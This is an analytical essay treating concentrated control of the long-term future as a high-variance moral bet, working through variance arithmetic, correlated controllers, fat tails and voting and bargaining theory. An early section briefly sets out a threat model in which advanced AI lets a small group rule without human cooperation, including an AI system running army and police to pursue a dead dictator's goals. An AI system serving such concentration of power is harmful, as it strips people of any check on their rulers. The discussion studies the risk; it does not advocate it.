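# Concentrated control of the long-term future as a high-variance moral bet

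## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Concentrated control of the long-term future would mean that one person or a small group decides what happens to nearly all the resources humanity will ever have. Under broad control, very many people with differing values would share that decision by voting, bargaining or each managing a separate portion. People usually compare the two by asking which is more just or less likely to end in tyranny, but the choice can also be treated as a bet. A single ruler might have wonderful values or terrible ones, while a crowd's values average out to something in between. On this view, concentrated control carries a real chance of the best future and a real chance of the worst, while broad control leads fairly dependably to a middling one. The bet might therefore appeal to someone who cares most about reaching the very best futures, but not to someone who cares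 most about avoiding the worst.

### What it means to control the future

A controller is anyone whose values determine how some part of the future's resources is used. Controllers need not manage anyone's daily life. The owner of a galaxy could decide that it will hold cities rather than a nature reserve, then let its inhabitants live as they please. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, considers a settlement on this scale. The majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia of a familiar kind, while a minority with more unusual values gets every other galaxy that humans can reach.

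*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns about the extreme case, in which a few people make every decision that matters for the future. Nobody is close to that now. By the profile's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. A coup in the strongest state would still leave every other state's institutions intact.

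Some writers take the extreme case seriously because of advanced AI. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of other people, who could refuse; the Manhattan Project alone employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems could do nearly all human work, 80,000 Hours argues, a small group could run an economy or an army without persuading anybody. A government that lived on revenue from AI companies would also lose its selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. To keep power, the group would also have to avoid what has ended totalitarian regimes so far, which 80,000 Hours lists as foreign competition, domestic resistance and failed succession in its article on stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever. AI-run weapons and surveillance might overcome foreign rivals and domestic resistance. A dictator could solve the succession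 problem by leaving the army and the police to an AI system that kept pursuing his goals after his death, with digital error correction to stop those goals from drifting. Control might also concentrate without a dictator. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill describes a society that passes more and more of its decisions to AI systems while a handful of companies determine how those systems use their discretion.

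Nobody knows well how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours multiplies rough guesses to get a chance below 1% of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century. One of those guesses is that a dictator who had the means and made the attempt would succeed 5% of the time. The economist Bryan Caplan has put at 5% the chance that a totalitarian world government arises within the next thousand years and then lasts for at least a thousand. Neither figure covers gentler forms of concentrated control, since a kindly or lazy ruler of everything would not be running a totalitarian state. Competition between AI companies may well prevent concentration by keeping systems of similar strength in many hands. Lock-in, the state in which nobody can any longer replace the values or rulers in charge, is also in doubt. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists it among the weakest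 points of the blog's case for the importance of this century, and calls the blog's main treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". Low odds don't defeat the argument about the bet, though, because it is about which of the two kinds of future someone should want if they could choose.

### Expected value, spread and tails

Futures can be compared by scoring each one as a share of attainable value, which is the value of the best future that anyone could bring about. The best future scores 100%, one that is neither better nor worse than nothing scores zero, and one that is worse than nothing scores below zero.

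In a simple hypothetical example, each person has a 10% chance of being someone who, given control of the whole future, would bring about the best attainable one, worth 100%. There is an 89% chance that they would spend everything on something worth 0%, such as an endless supply of shrines to themselves. There is a 1% chance that they would create a world so full of suffering that it is worth −100%.

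The expected value, or mean, of a throw is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For one coin it is 0.10 × 100% + 0.89 × 0% + 0.01 × (−100%) = 9%. No single throw gives 9%, but the results would average about 9% over a great many throws.

Next, suppose a hundred people each control one hundredth of everything. Each throws a coin for their own share, and the results are added together. The expected value is still 9%, because each share has the same expected value, in proportion to its size, as the whole had before. But the spread of outcomes around that mean is much smaller. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean, weighted by probability. The standard deviation is about 32 percentage points for one coin and about 3 for a hundred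 coins. With a hundred coins, the future is worth between 3% and 15% nineteen times in twenty.

The tails of a distribution are the unlikely outcomes at its very good and very bad ends, and a tail is fat when those extremes are relatively probable. With one coin, a perfect future has a probability of one in ten and a horrific one a probability of one in a hundred. With a hundred coins, a perfect future would need a hundred heads, which practically never happens, and the total drops below zero only about once in two thousand tries. Using a hundred coins instead of one therefore gives up the one-in-ten chance of perfection and removes nearly all the danger, while the average stays at 9%. The coin's odds are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off that the argument is about.

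### The argument step by step

In full the argument has six steps. The brackets name the later sections that test each one.

1. People differ enormously in what they would do with the future, and the futures they would make differ just as much in moral worth. (*The good and the bad extremes of one-person rule*; *Whether controllers' values improve or diverge once they hold power*.)
2. A few controllers are a small sample of humanity, so their values may lie far from the average in either direction. (*How the number of controllers changes the range of outcomes*; *Evidence on whether single rulers and small groups vary more*.)
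3. Broad control averages: the outcome lies close to the mean of what all the controllers would have done separately. (*How collective procedures turn many people's values into one outcome*.)
4. That mean is mediocre, a small share of attainable value. (*Trade between controllers with different values*; *Goods that many people each value a little*; *Threats and destructive actors when many hold power*.)
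5. Concentrated control therefore widens the spread of outcomes and leaves the mean where it was. (*How the number of controllers changes the range of outcomes*; *How value depends on the share of resources a view controls*.)
6. Whether to prefer it therefore depends on one's attitude to risk. (*Risk-averse decision theories and the choice of controller*; *Irreversibility and the correction of errors*.)

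"Moral worth" in step 1 means worth according to the correct moral view, if there is one. Anyone who doubts that there is can read it as worth according to whoever is judging. Either way, the step may look too strong, since people of very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought replies that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can easily agree on them without sharing deeper values. Once technology had supplied them to everybody, people would turn to what they value for its own sake. A life engineered for the most intense pleasure would then look less and less like one engineered to satisfy a person's preferences, and somebody who valued one of these might see little value in the other.

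Step 4 rests on the idea that near-best futures are a narrow target, so most ways of using the cosmos would lose most of the possible value. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be, and Forethought records that he has since moved to between 5% and 10%. (Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series the essay belongs to, calls this quantity "Flourishing".) He changed his estimate largely because people with different values might trade, which would let broad control do better than plain averaging. A narrow target implies a low average only if few controllers aim at the good, or if those who do get in each other's way. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to make them.

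"Mediocre" is also easy to misread. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that a world could reach a tiny share of attainable value and still be wildly better than the present one, with real joy, freedom and discovery. Its score is low only because the best future would be so much better again. Someone who finds it hard to care about the difference between a very good world and the best one will also find it hard to care about the bet, because that difference is what the gambler hopes to win.

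Steps 2 and 5 have come up in almost exactly this form. Forethought claims that a small group in power would be less likely to contain anyone with the correct moral view. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there, OscarD, replied that if chance picks the group, a small one is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people, so making it smaller "just increases the variance". MacAskill answered that this was the argument they had meant to make. Both he and OscarD count the higher variance against concentration. They expect that, because of trade, having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1% there, so a wide spread of possible proportions lowers the expected value of the future even when the average proportion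 stays the same.

Someone who thinks that each extra share of power in good hands adds the same amount of value, and who simply maximises expected value, should be indifferent between staking the whole future on one coin toss and dividing it among a hundred. Preferring the single toss requires a further reason. One would be the view that a future half devoted to the right things is worth much less than half of the best future. Another would be a taste for risk. The better best case is not enough to justify the bet, because the mean is the same and the worst case is correspondingly worse.

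The coin analogy also makes concentration look better than it should, because it treats rulers as random draws from humanity. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that many routes to extreme power select for bad people, which would lower the average outcome as well as widen the spread. It adds that a few people who seize power together are likely to be close-knit and have similar backgrounds. Power shared among ten colleagues from one laboratory may therefore be almost as much of a gamble as power held by one person.

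The bet concerns a controller whose values nobody knows beforehand. Someone who trusted their own values might instead conclude from steps 1 and 4 that they should try to become the controller. Forethought mostly rejects this, using a small calculation. Suppose values never converge, you hold a billionth of the world's power, and a lifetime of striving multiplies your share a hundredfold. In the essay's example, the future then achieves about a millionth of what it would if you had everything. If instead many people would converge on much the same values under good conditions, the future is worth far more to begin with, and Forethought thinks a life of ordinary, cooperative work could improve it by more than one part in a million.

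### Where people stand

Some writers expect a ruler who has nothing left to fear and can always get honest advice to become a better person over time, and so probably to do well by nearly everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Convergence and Compromise* that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of reaching a mostly great future. The dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and largely succeed in achieving it. If this is right, step 1 is false, at least for the long run, because it hardly matters who takes power if most rulers would eventually bring about a similarly good future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is pretty unlikely, and were struck to find the belief even among people who doubt that there are objective moral truths for a dictator to discover.

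Others think broad control does best if the people who share it can trade. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends that society "distribute power widely", arguing that the gains from trade grow with the number of people who share power. On this view, step 4 is the mistake, and the hundred coins in the example score badly only because their owners never trade with one another.

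Some people reject the bet whatever its expected value. One reason is that nobody could undo a bad result, and 80,000 Hours describes permanent totalitarian rule as being as bad as extinction, or even worse. Another is that extreme concentration is unfair and many of the ways of bringing it about, especially coups, are illegitimate. Forethought grants both points but leaves them out of its calculations. Someone who gives them decisive weight can reject the bet without working out the odds.

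## How the number of controllers changes the range of outcomes

Steps 2 and 5 of the argument are claims about sampling, and the arithmetic that pollsters use is enough to check them. Suppose that a share p of humanity holds good values, so that any of these people would put whatever they controlled to the best possible use, while everyone else would produce nothing of value. Chance picks N people from the whole population. Each gets an equal share of the future's resources and uses it without regard to the others. The future's score, as a share of attainable value, is then just the fraction of resources in good hands. (The coin example also had a small chance of a harmful controller. Leaving that out keeps the formulas short, and the same formulas cover harm as long as it grows in proportion to the share that harmful people hold.)

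### The basic model

With one controller, the score is 100% with probability p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is p. Dividing control among N people does not change this expected value.

The number of controllers changes the variance of their average score. A single controller's score lies 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, so the total for N controllers has a variance of N × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by N to get the average divides its variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many controllers.

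If one person in a hundred holds good values, the results are as follows.

| Controllers | Expected share in good hands | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance that no controller is good | Chance that good controllers hold over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 5.7 | 97% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% | practically nil |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | practically nil | practically nil |

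As the number of controllers grows, the chance of a very good future falls much faster than the standard deviation. With three controllers, the standard deviation is still more than half what it is with one, but the chance that good people hold most of the resources drops from one in a hundred to three in ten thousand. Someone who likes the bet because it might produce the best futures would lose nearly all of that chance by moving from one controller to three.

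The chance that no controller is good has no effect on the mean here, because each good person controls only an equal share. It would matter a lot if a lone good controller could get more than an equal share by bargaining with people who want other things. *Trade between controllers with different values* covers a model of rare altruists in which this happens.

### Why a random cut in numbers is pure added risk

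Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk* (1970) compares gambles with the same mean and proves that three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent. In the first, the riskier gamble is the safer one plus noise, a random amount that averages zero whatever the safer gamble's result. In the second, the riskier gamble has more probability at both ends and less in the middle. In the third, every risk-averse person likes the riskier gamble less, where a risk-averse person values each extra unit of the outcome less than the one before. Economists call the change from the safer gamble to the riskier one a mean-preserving spread.

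Concentrating control by lottery is a change of this kind. Suppose there are a hundred controllers, and a fraction x of resources is in good hands. If one of the hundred is drawn by lot and given everything, that fraction becomes 100% with probability x and zero with probability 1 − x, so its average is still x. The lottery widens the range of outcomes without changing the average. Cutting the hundred down to ten by lot has the same effect, because a random subset has, on average, the same make-up as the whole. Anyone risk-averse would therefore rather keep the hundred, while anyone risk-loving would rather have the lottery. Which of these attitudes is reasonable depends partly on what a larger share of good resources is worth, the subject of *How value depends on the share of resources a view controls*.

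Higher variance alone does not mean that every risk-averse person would prefer the alternative. Suppose one regime has even odds of a future worth nothing or one worth 20%, and another has a 90% chance of a future worth 5% and a 10% chance of one worth 55%. Both average 10%. The second has the higher standard deviation, 15 points against 10, but a cautious person who mainly wants to avoid anything below 5% would choose it. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that two gambles with the same mean can be impossible to rank, because some risk-averse people prefer one and some prefer the other. This could easily happen when comparing a particular junta with a particular parliament, but not when comparing a hundred random people with one of them.

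### Controllers who resemble each other

Members of the close-knit groups that tend to seize power together tend to have similar values. The correlation r measures this similarity, from 0 when knowing one member's values doesn't help predict another's to 1 when all members have the same values. If 1% of people have good values and r is 0.2, learning that one member has good values raises the probability that any other member does from 1% to about 21%.

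The variance of the group's average now includes a term for every pair of members as well as for every member. The appendix to *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates among AI agents, gives the full calculation. With equal shares, the result is the variance for one controller multiplied by r + (1 − r)/N, where N is the number of controllers and r can be the average correlation over all the pairs. Adding controllers shrinks (1 − r)/N but doesn't change r.

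A group's effective number is the number of independent controllers, with equal shares, who would produce the same variance. For a hundred close associates with r = 0.2, the factor is 0.208, close to the 0.2 for five independent controllers, so their effective number is about five. Their standard deviation is about 4.5 points, compared with 1 point for a hundred independent controllers.

Recruiting more people of the same kind barely helps. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) notes, in its treatment of majority votes, that at a fixed correlation r the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.2 that ceiling is five. Ten associates count as 3.6, and a million count as about five. Medical surveys that sample patients clinic by clinic have the same problem. In the extreme case, according to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, all the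 patients of a clinic are identical, and measuring a second one adds nothing. Much the same applies to a ruler's advisers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that sources with linked errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, but even a weak resemblance of r = 0.02 makes a hundred controllers equivalent to about 34 independent ones. Forethought guesses that resemblance is a less serious problem when power concentrates among owners of capital than when a small group seizes it. If so, the owners' effective number would be closer to their headcount.

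The effective number describes the variance but can mislead about the chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all hundred associates share one person's values, and that otherwise their values are independent. The chance that none of them is good is then 49%, and the chance that good people hold more than half of everything is one in 500. Now suppose instead that the hundred form five independent cliques of twenty, and that everyone in a clique has the same values. The effective number is again about five, but the chance that nobody is good is now 95%, and the chance of a good majority is about one in 100,000. The two groups have almost the same standard deviation, but a gambler who wants the best futures should much prefer the first.

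Correlation can also be negative, which makes a group vary less than strangers would. A constitution could reserve seats for every large moral tradition, in proportion to its following. If it also reserved one seat in a hundred for people with good values, the share in good hands would be 1% every time and the spread would be zero. (Nobody could write that rule without already knowing which values are good, but seats for the main traditions might go part of the way.)

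Uncertainty about p, the chance that a random controller is good, makes even complete strangers correlated. Forethought very roughly estimates that between one in four and one in a million people would end up with the right values and enough commitment to act on them. Suppose the uncertainty is much smaller, with p equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. A single random controller still has a 1% chance of being good. But with ten thousand controllers, the share who are good has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, nine times what it would be if p were known to be 1%. Their effective number can't exceed about 120, however many people are added. Broad control is therefore also a gamble on what people in general are like, and adding more people doesn't reduce that risk.

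### Unequal shares

A headcount also overstates the effective number of controllers when some hold far more than others. With unequal shares, the variance of the outcome is the variance for one controller times the sum of the squared shares, and the effective number is one divided by that sum. For a hundred controllers with 1% each, the sum is 0.01, so they count as a hundred. If one of them holds half of everything and the other ninety-nine split the rest equally, the sum is about 0.25, so the hundred count as about four.

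The effective number of controllers depends mostly on the largest share. Someone who holds half contributes 0.25 to the sum of squared shares, so the effective number cannot exceed four, even if billions of people divide the other half. If the largest share is 10%, the limit is a hundred. Forethought notes that if machines replaced labour, wealth might concentrate among the owners of capital, which people hold far more unequally than they hold the ability to work. The number of owners would then be a poor guide to how much the future depended on a few of them. Unequal shares and similarity between controllers both raise the variance. If s is the sum of the squared shares, the variance factor for controllers with correlation r is r + (1 − r)s. Four groups of owners who went to the same schools could therefore produce nearly as much variance as a single controller.

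### When the draw is not random

The mean stays at p in all of these cases because the controllers are chosen at random. Few rulers are chosen that way, and *The good and the bad extremes of one-person rule* discusses why those who do gain power may be worse than average. If controllers instead come from a group in which a share q hold good values, the expected score is q instead of p, and the variance is q(1 − q)/N.

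Suppose the route to power halves the chance that a ruler is good, from 1% to 0.5%. A single ruler then has an expected score of 0.5%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The standard deviation is lower than for a ruler picked by lot because a good ruler is less likely. The gamble also has a lower mean than a very broad group that reliably scores 1%, so it is no longer a mean-preserving spread, and someone who maximises expected value has a reason to refuse it. Only a person who thought the perfect future more than 200 times as good as one that scores 1% would still accept, but on the plain scale it is 100 times as good.

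Adding controllers doesn't fix this. If ten thousand people came to power by the same route, the standard deviation of their collective score would be less than a tenth of a point, but the score would still center on the wrong number. Selection could in principle work the other way if people had some means of finding better-than-average rulers. Concentration would then raise both the mean and the spread, and even some risk-averse people might want it.

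### When a few controllers matter far more than the rest

The discussion so far assumes that all good controllers are equally good. But if near-best futures are a narrow target, moral worth may vary enormously, with a few people making futures hundreds of times better than decent people would. The distribution would then have a fat tail, so the average would converge slowly as the number of controllers grows.

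Statisticians often describe a fat tail by an exponent, α. The chance that a draw exceeds a large value x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. When α is above 2, the variance is finite, and the distance between the average of N draws and the true mean eventually shrinks with the square root of N. When α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, and the typical distance shrinks in proportion to N^(1/α − 1). A hundred controllers would usually narrow the range by a factor of 10 if the variance is finite, but by a factor of only 4.6 at α = 1.5 and 2.5 at α = 1.25.

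Even when the variance is finite, the square-root rule can take a very large number of draws to set in. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) measured how many draws from a fat-tailed distribution give an average as stable as 30 draws from a normal distribution. With α = 3, a symmetric distribution (Student's t) needs 120 draws and a one-sided one (the Pareto distribution) needs 543. Under the "80/20" rule, where a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total and α is about 1.14, it takes more than a billion extra draws. Taleb is mostly concerned with data and finance, but he notes that the same arithmetic applies to splitting a fixed sum among more investments. Splitting the future among more controllers has the same structure.

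At α = 1, averaging no longer narrows the range of outcomes at all. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell shape with tails so fat that it has no mean. The average of any number of independent Cauchy draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw, because one extreme draw dominates the total. To move the average of N controllers by some large amount x, a single controller must produce an outcome of about N times x. Each controller is N times less likely to do that than to produce x, but there are N controllers who might, so the two effects cancel. If moral worth were distributed like this, a million controllers would be as much of a gamble as one. Step 3 of the argument would fail, and a gambler would gain nothing from concentration. It would also make no sense to say that concentration leaves the mean unchanged, because there would be no mean.

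Scores that are shares of attainable value can't follow a Cauchy distribution, since no score can exceed 100%. If the worst futures have a floor too, the variance is finite, and averaging over enough controllers must eventually narrow the range of outcomes. When scores run from zero to 100% and average 1%, no distribution has a higher variance than the yes-or-no model with p = 1%. Fat tails still affect the size of the spread compared with the mean. Getting the standard deviation down to a tenth of the expected score takes about 300 controllers if one person in four has good values, 10,000 if one in a hundred does, and a hundred million if one in a million does. In that last case, a ruling class of a million people would be no safer than the hundred controllers in the table, because it would have a 37% chance of containing nobody with good values.

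## How collective procedures turn many people's values into one outcome

If every controller manages a separate share of the future, the total is an average of what they would each have done. But under most forms of broad control, people vote, elect a government or negotiate, and one decision applies to everybody. How close that decision comes to the average depends on the procedure, and the same people can get very different futures under different rules.

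### Five procedures for one electorate

Suppose a society must decide, once, how far future people may redesign human nature, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (beyond recognition). Forty-five percent of voters want 0, 35% want 40 and 20% want 100. Unless stated otherwise, voters like a position less the further it is from their favourite, which political scientists call their ideal point.

Under plurality rule, the position with the most first choices wins, which is 0. The median is the ideal point of the middle voter when voters are ordered by ideal point, which is 40. The mean is 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.20 × 100 = 34. Under a random ballot, the outcome is the choice of one voter drawn at random, so it is 0, 40 or 100 with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. Division gives each group a share of resources in proportion to its numbers and lets it use that share as it likes.

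To score the positions on this line, we need to assume how much each is worth. Suppose near-best futures are such a narrow target that only one position has any value.

| Procedure | Outcome | Value if only 40 is any good | Value if only 100 is any good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Mean | 34 | 0% | 0% |
| Random ballot | 0, 40 or 100 | 35% chance of 100% | 20% chance of 100% |
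| Division | each group runs its share | 35% | 20% |

Only division behaves as step 3 of the argument assumes, and only if value grows in proportion to resources (discussed in *How value depends on the share of resources a view controls*). The random ballot has the same expected value as division but as much spread as one-person rule. The other three procedures produce the same outcome every time, but that outcome can be perfect or worthless, and a compromise in the middle of the line need not have a middling value.

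### Why majorities pick the median

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that the median beats every alternative in a majority vote if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite position and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. At least half the voters then prefer the median to any given alternative, whether higher or lower. In the example, the voters at 40 and 100, who make up 55%, prefer 40 to any lower position, and the voters at 0 and 40, who make up 80%, prefer it to any higher one.

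The same logic applies to elections. Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs studied two candidates who care only about winning. Both end up promising the median, because a candidate who promises anything else loses to a rival who promises the median. *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (Duggan, 2004) surveys the later work and reports that the result also holds when candidates care only about policy, as long as their ideal points lie on opposite sides of the median. If the median is 40, a candidate whose ideal point is 0 and another whose ideal point is 100 would both campaign on 40. These models assume that the winner keeps the promise.

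Under majority rule, how far away the losing voters are doesn't affect the outcome. If the 20% at 100 moved to 60, the mean would fall to 26 and the median would stay at 40. But when a group is close to half the electorate, a small shift can make the median jump. If six voters in every hundred moved from 40 to 0, the group at 0 would grow to 51%, and the median would drop from 40 to 0, while the mean would fall only from 34 to about 32. An assembly of 101 people drawn by lot from the original electorate would have a median of 0 about 16% of the time, but an assembly of ten thousand almost never would.

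### Elections that lead to the mean

Real candidates can't be sure how anyone will vote, because some voters like a candidate's face or distrust the candidate's party. In models of probabilistic voting, a better policy only raises the chance of winning someone's vote. A candidate who wants as many votes as possible then has a reason to care about how strongly people feel, because a big improvement for one voter raises that chance by more than a small improvement for another.

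Suppose a voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal point, so each step away hurts more the further the policy already is from that point. For a candidate at 34, a small step up raises dissatisfaction among the voters at 0 at a rate of 0.45 × 68 = 30.6. It lowers dissatisfaction among the voters at 40 and 100 at a combined rate of 0.35 × 12 + 0.20 × 132, which is also 30.6. The candidate can't gain by moving in either direction. Duggan credits this "mean voter" theorem to the political scientist Melvin Hinich.

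The outcome is the plain mean only if all voters respond equally to policy. More generally, Banks and Duggan show in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* that when candidates settle on fixed positions, those positions maximise a weighted sum of voters' satisfaction. If the voters at 100 were twice as ready as everyone else to switch candidates over policy, each of them would count double and the outcome would be 45. Even with a broad electorate, the outcome can therefore lean towards the values of swing voters.

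A little uncertainty about voters doesn't shift the result from 40 to 34 either. Hinich thought that the median result might appear only because voters were assumed to be perfectly predictable. According to Duggan, later work found that when voters are nearly predictable, candidates have no fixed position to settle on, so they vary their promises unpredictably but nearly always stay close to the median. This society's elections might therefore produce 40 if its voters are predictable and something like 34 if they aren't.

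### When majorities go round in circles

All of this depends on voters liking positions less the further they are from their ideal, which may not be true of people with strong moral convictions. Suppose the 20% at 100 think half-hearted redesign is the worst of both worlds and would rather have 0 than 40, and the 35% at 40 would rather have 100 than 0. Then 0 beats 40 by 65 to 35, 40 beats 100 by 80 to 20, and 100 beats 0 by 55 to 45, so every option loses to another. If the society votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

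Cycles are much harder to avoid when people vote on more than one question at once. Suppose the same society also decides what percentage of its effort should go to the pursuit of knowledge rather than pleasure. The groups that want a redesign of 0 and 100 both want 50 here, and the group that wants 40 wants 70. Each group prefers packages closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line. Any two groups make a majority, so a proposal passes if two of them prefer it to the current package.

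| Package (redesign, knowledge) | Distance for the 45% | Distance for the 35% | Distance for the 20% | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 55 (the start) | 50.2 | 18.0 | 50.2 | |
| 35, 85 | 49.5 | 15.8 | 73.8 | the 45% and the 35% |
| 35, 20 | 46.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 | the 45% and the 20% |
| 65, 100 | 82.0 | 39.1 | 61.0 | the 35% and the 20% |

After three majority votes, all three groups are further from their ideals than when they started. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that with several issues, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that everybody likes less than the first. The exception is a central point around which the other voters form pairs that pull in opposite directions. A tiny change in anyone's preferences can destroy that balance.

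Agenda setters seldom have this much power in real politics. If they did, broad control would have no dependable outcome, and whoever set the agenda would in effect be a single controller. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains what limits them. The agenda setter would have to know everyone's preferences, and voters would have to support proposals they barely prefer to the current one. Voters who knew the whole agenda beforehand could vote tactically to stop the agenda setter. Many parliaments also vote on the status quo last, so the final proposal has to beat it. Under that rule, the last package in the table would lose unanimously.

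Feld and colleagues also found it much easier to move an electorate towards the centre than away from it. Moving it outward takes either a very long series of votes or wild swings like those in the table. They measure how easy this is by the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. The smaller the yolk, the less an agenda-setter can do. Broad control therefore probably tends towards the middle, but less reliably in a society made up of a few like-minded blocs or one where a single office decides what comes to a vote.

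Requiring more than a simple majority is another remedy. According to *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991), under certain conditions no proposal can get 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite, however many issues there are. In the original one-line example, 34 would survive under a 64% rule, because 40 gets only 55% against it. But 0 would survive too, for the same reason. A high threshold protects whatever is already in place, so the outcome depends heavily on where a society starts.

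### The random ballot

A random ballot is as much of a gamble as a dictator chosen by lot, with a standard deviation of about 37 points in the example however many people vote. Unlike a real dictatorship, it doesn't favour ruthless people, because nobody has to fight for power, and holding power can't change the winner's choice, because they have already cast their ballot. Anyone who likes the bet on concentrated control should therefore prefer a random ballot to a real dictatorship.

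Unlike most voting rules, random ballots also give nobody a reason to lie. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter wants it to name their true favourite. If a society instead averaged the positions people reported, the 35% who want 40 could claim to want 57, which would bring the average to 40. Under plurality rule, the 20% who want 100 could vote for 40 to keep out 0, and 40 would win. So if people vote tactically, averaging and plurality rule both give the median here.

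Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out which voting methods involving chance never let anyone gain by misreporting their ranking. Suppose a society choosing among at least three options wants such a method, and also wants it never to pick an option when there is another that everyone prefers. It must then choose a person at random, not necessarily with equal chances, and adopt that person's favourite, a result the literature credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

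It could still narrow the spread of outcomes by holding many separate draws, say one for each of a hundred regions, as with the hundred coins.

### Bargaining and what happens without a deal

People can also negotiate until everyone agrees. The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution, which is the deal that gives the largest product when each person's gain, compared with having no deal, is multiplied together. If one person gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution tends to give everybody something.

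Even with the same voters and the same values, the result of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. Suppose every voter in the example bargains, with dissatisfaction again equal to squared distance. If failure leaves human nature as it is, the 45% who want 0 have nothing to gain from a deal and refuse every offer, so the outcome is 0. If failure leads to a random ballot, the outcome is 34. Compared with the ballot, a certain 34 reduces every voter's dissatisfaction by the same amount, and no other deal gives a larger product of these reductions. If failure would be a disaster that each voter finds as bad as a policy 100 points from their ideal, the outcome is about 38.5.

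Elections can produce the same outcome as bargaining. Peter Coughlin and Shmuel Nitzan's *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* models voters whose chance of choosing a candidate depends on the ratio of the satisfaction they would get from each of the two candidates. Both candidates then adopt the policy that maximises the product of voters' satisfaction, as a Nash bargain would. If satisfaction is zero at 100 points from a voter's ideal, that policy is again about 38.5.

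Forethought also points out that people whose values require vast resources could strike a better deal before everyone becomes rich than afterwards. Many people badly want a few things, such as health and security, and would also like an unlimited amount of something else. In a bargain held today, health and security alone might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods and value each further unit of resources as much as the last, so satisfying them takes more resources. *Trade between controllers with different values* covers such exchanges.

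### When voters are looking for an answer

A vote can record what people want or what they believe to be right, and the ballots look the same either way. If the 45% in the example simply prefer unaltered humans, they can't be mistaken, and a procedure can only be more or less fair to them. But if they are trying to judge which future is best, some groups are wrong, and a procedure can be better or worse at identifying which groups those are. Forethought notes that a process designed to give everyone what they want can have very different results from one designed to pool everyone's best guesses.

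The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, proved the basic result about guesses, now known as the jury theorem. It applies when voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The more voters there are, the more likely the majority is to be right, and the probability approaches certainty. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, getting above 80% takes 1,771 voters who are right 51% of the time, but only 17 who are right 60% of the time.

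Under broad control, a crowd of moral judges who are each right 51% of the time could then choose the best future almost every time, while a single ruler drawn from the crowd would do so only 51% of the time. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, while a single ruler would be right 49% of the time. In that case, concentrating control would raise both the expected value of the future and its spread.

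Shared errors weaken the optimistic result. Voters read the same news and learn the same concepts, so their errors are correlated even if they never talk. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single reading of the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters' errors are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as the evidence they share. But when that evidence is misleading, most people are more likely to be wrong than right.

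A repaired theorem assumes only that helpful circumstances are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better, but only up to a limit. Suppose that shared circumstances help 70% of the time, making each voter right 51% of the time, and mislead 30% of the time, making each voter right 49% of the time. The average voter is then right 50.4% of the time. A majority of ten thousand voters is right about 69% of the time, and no electorate can exceed 70%.

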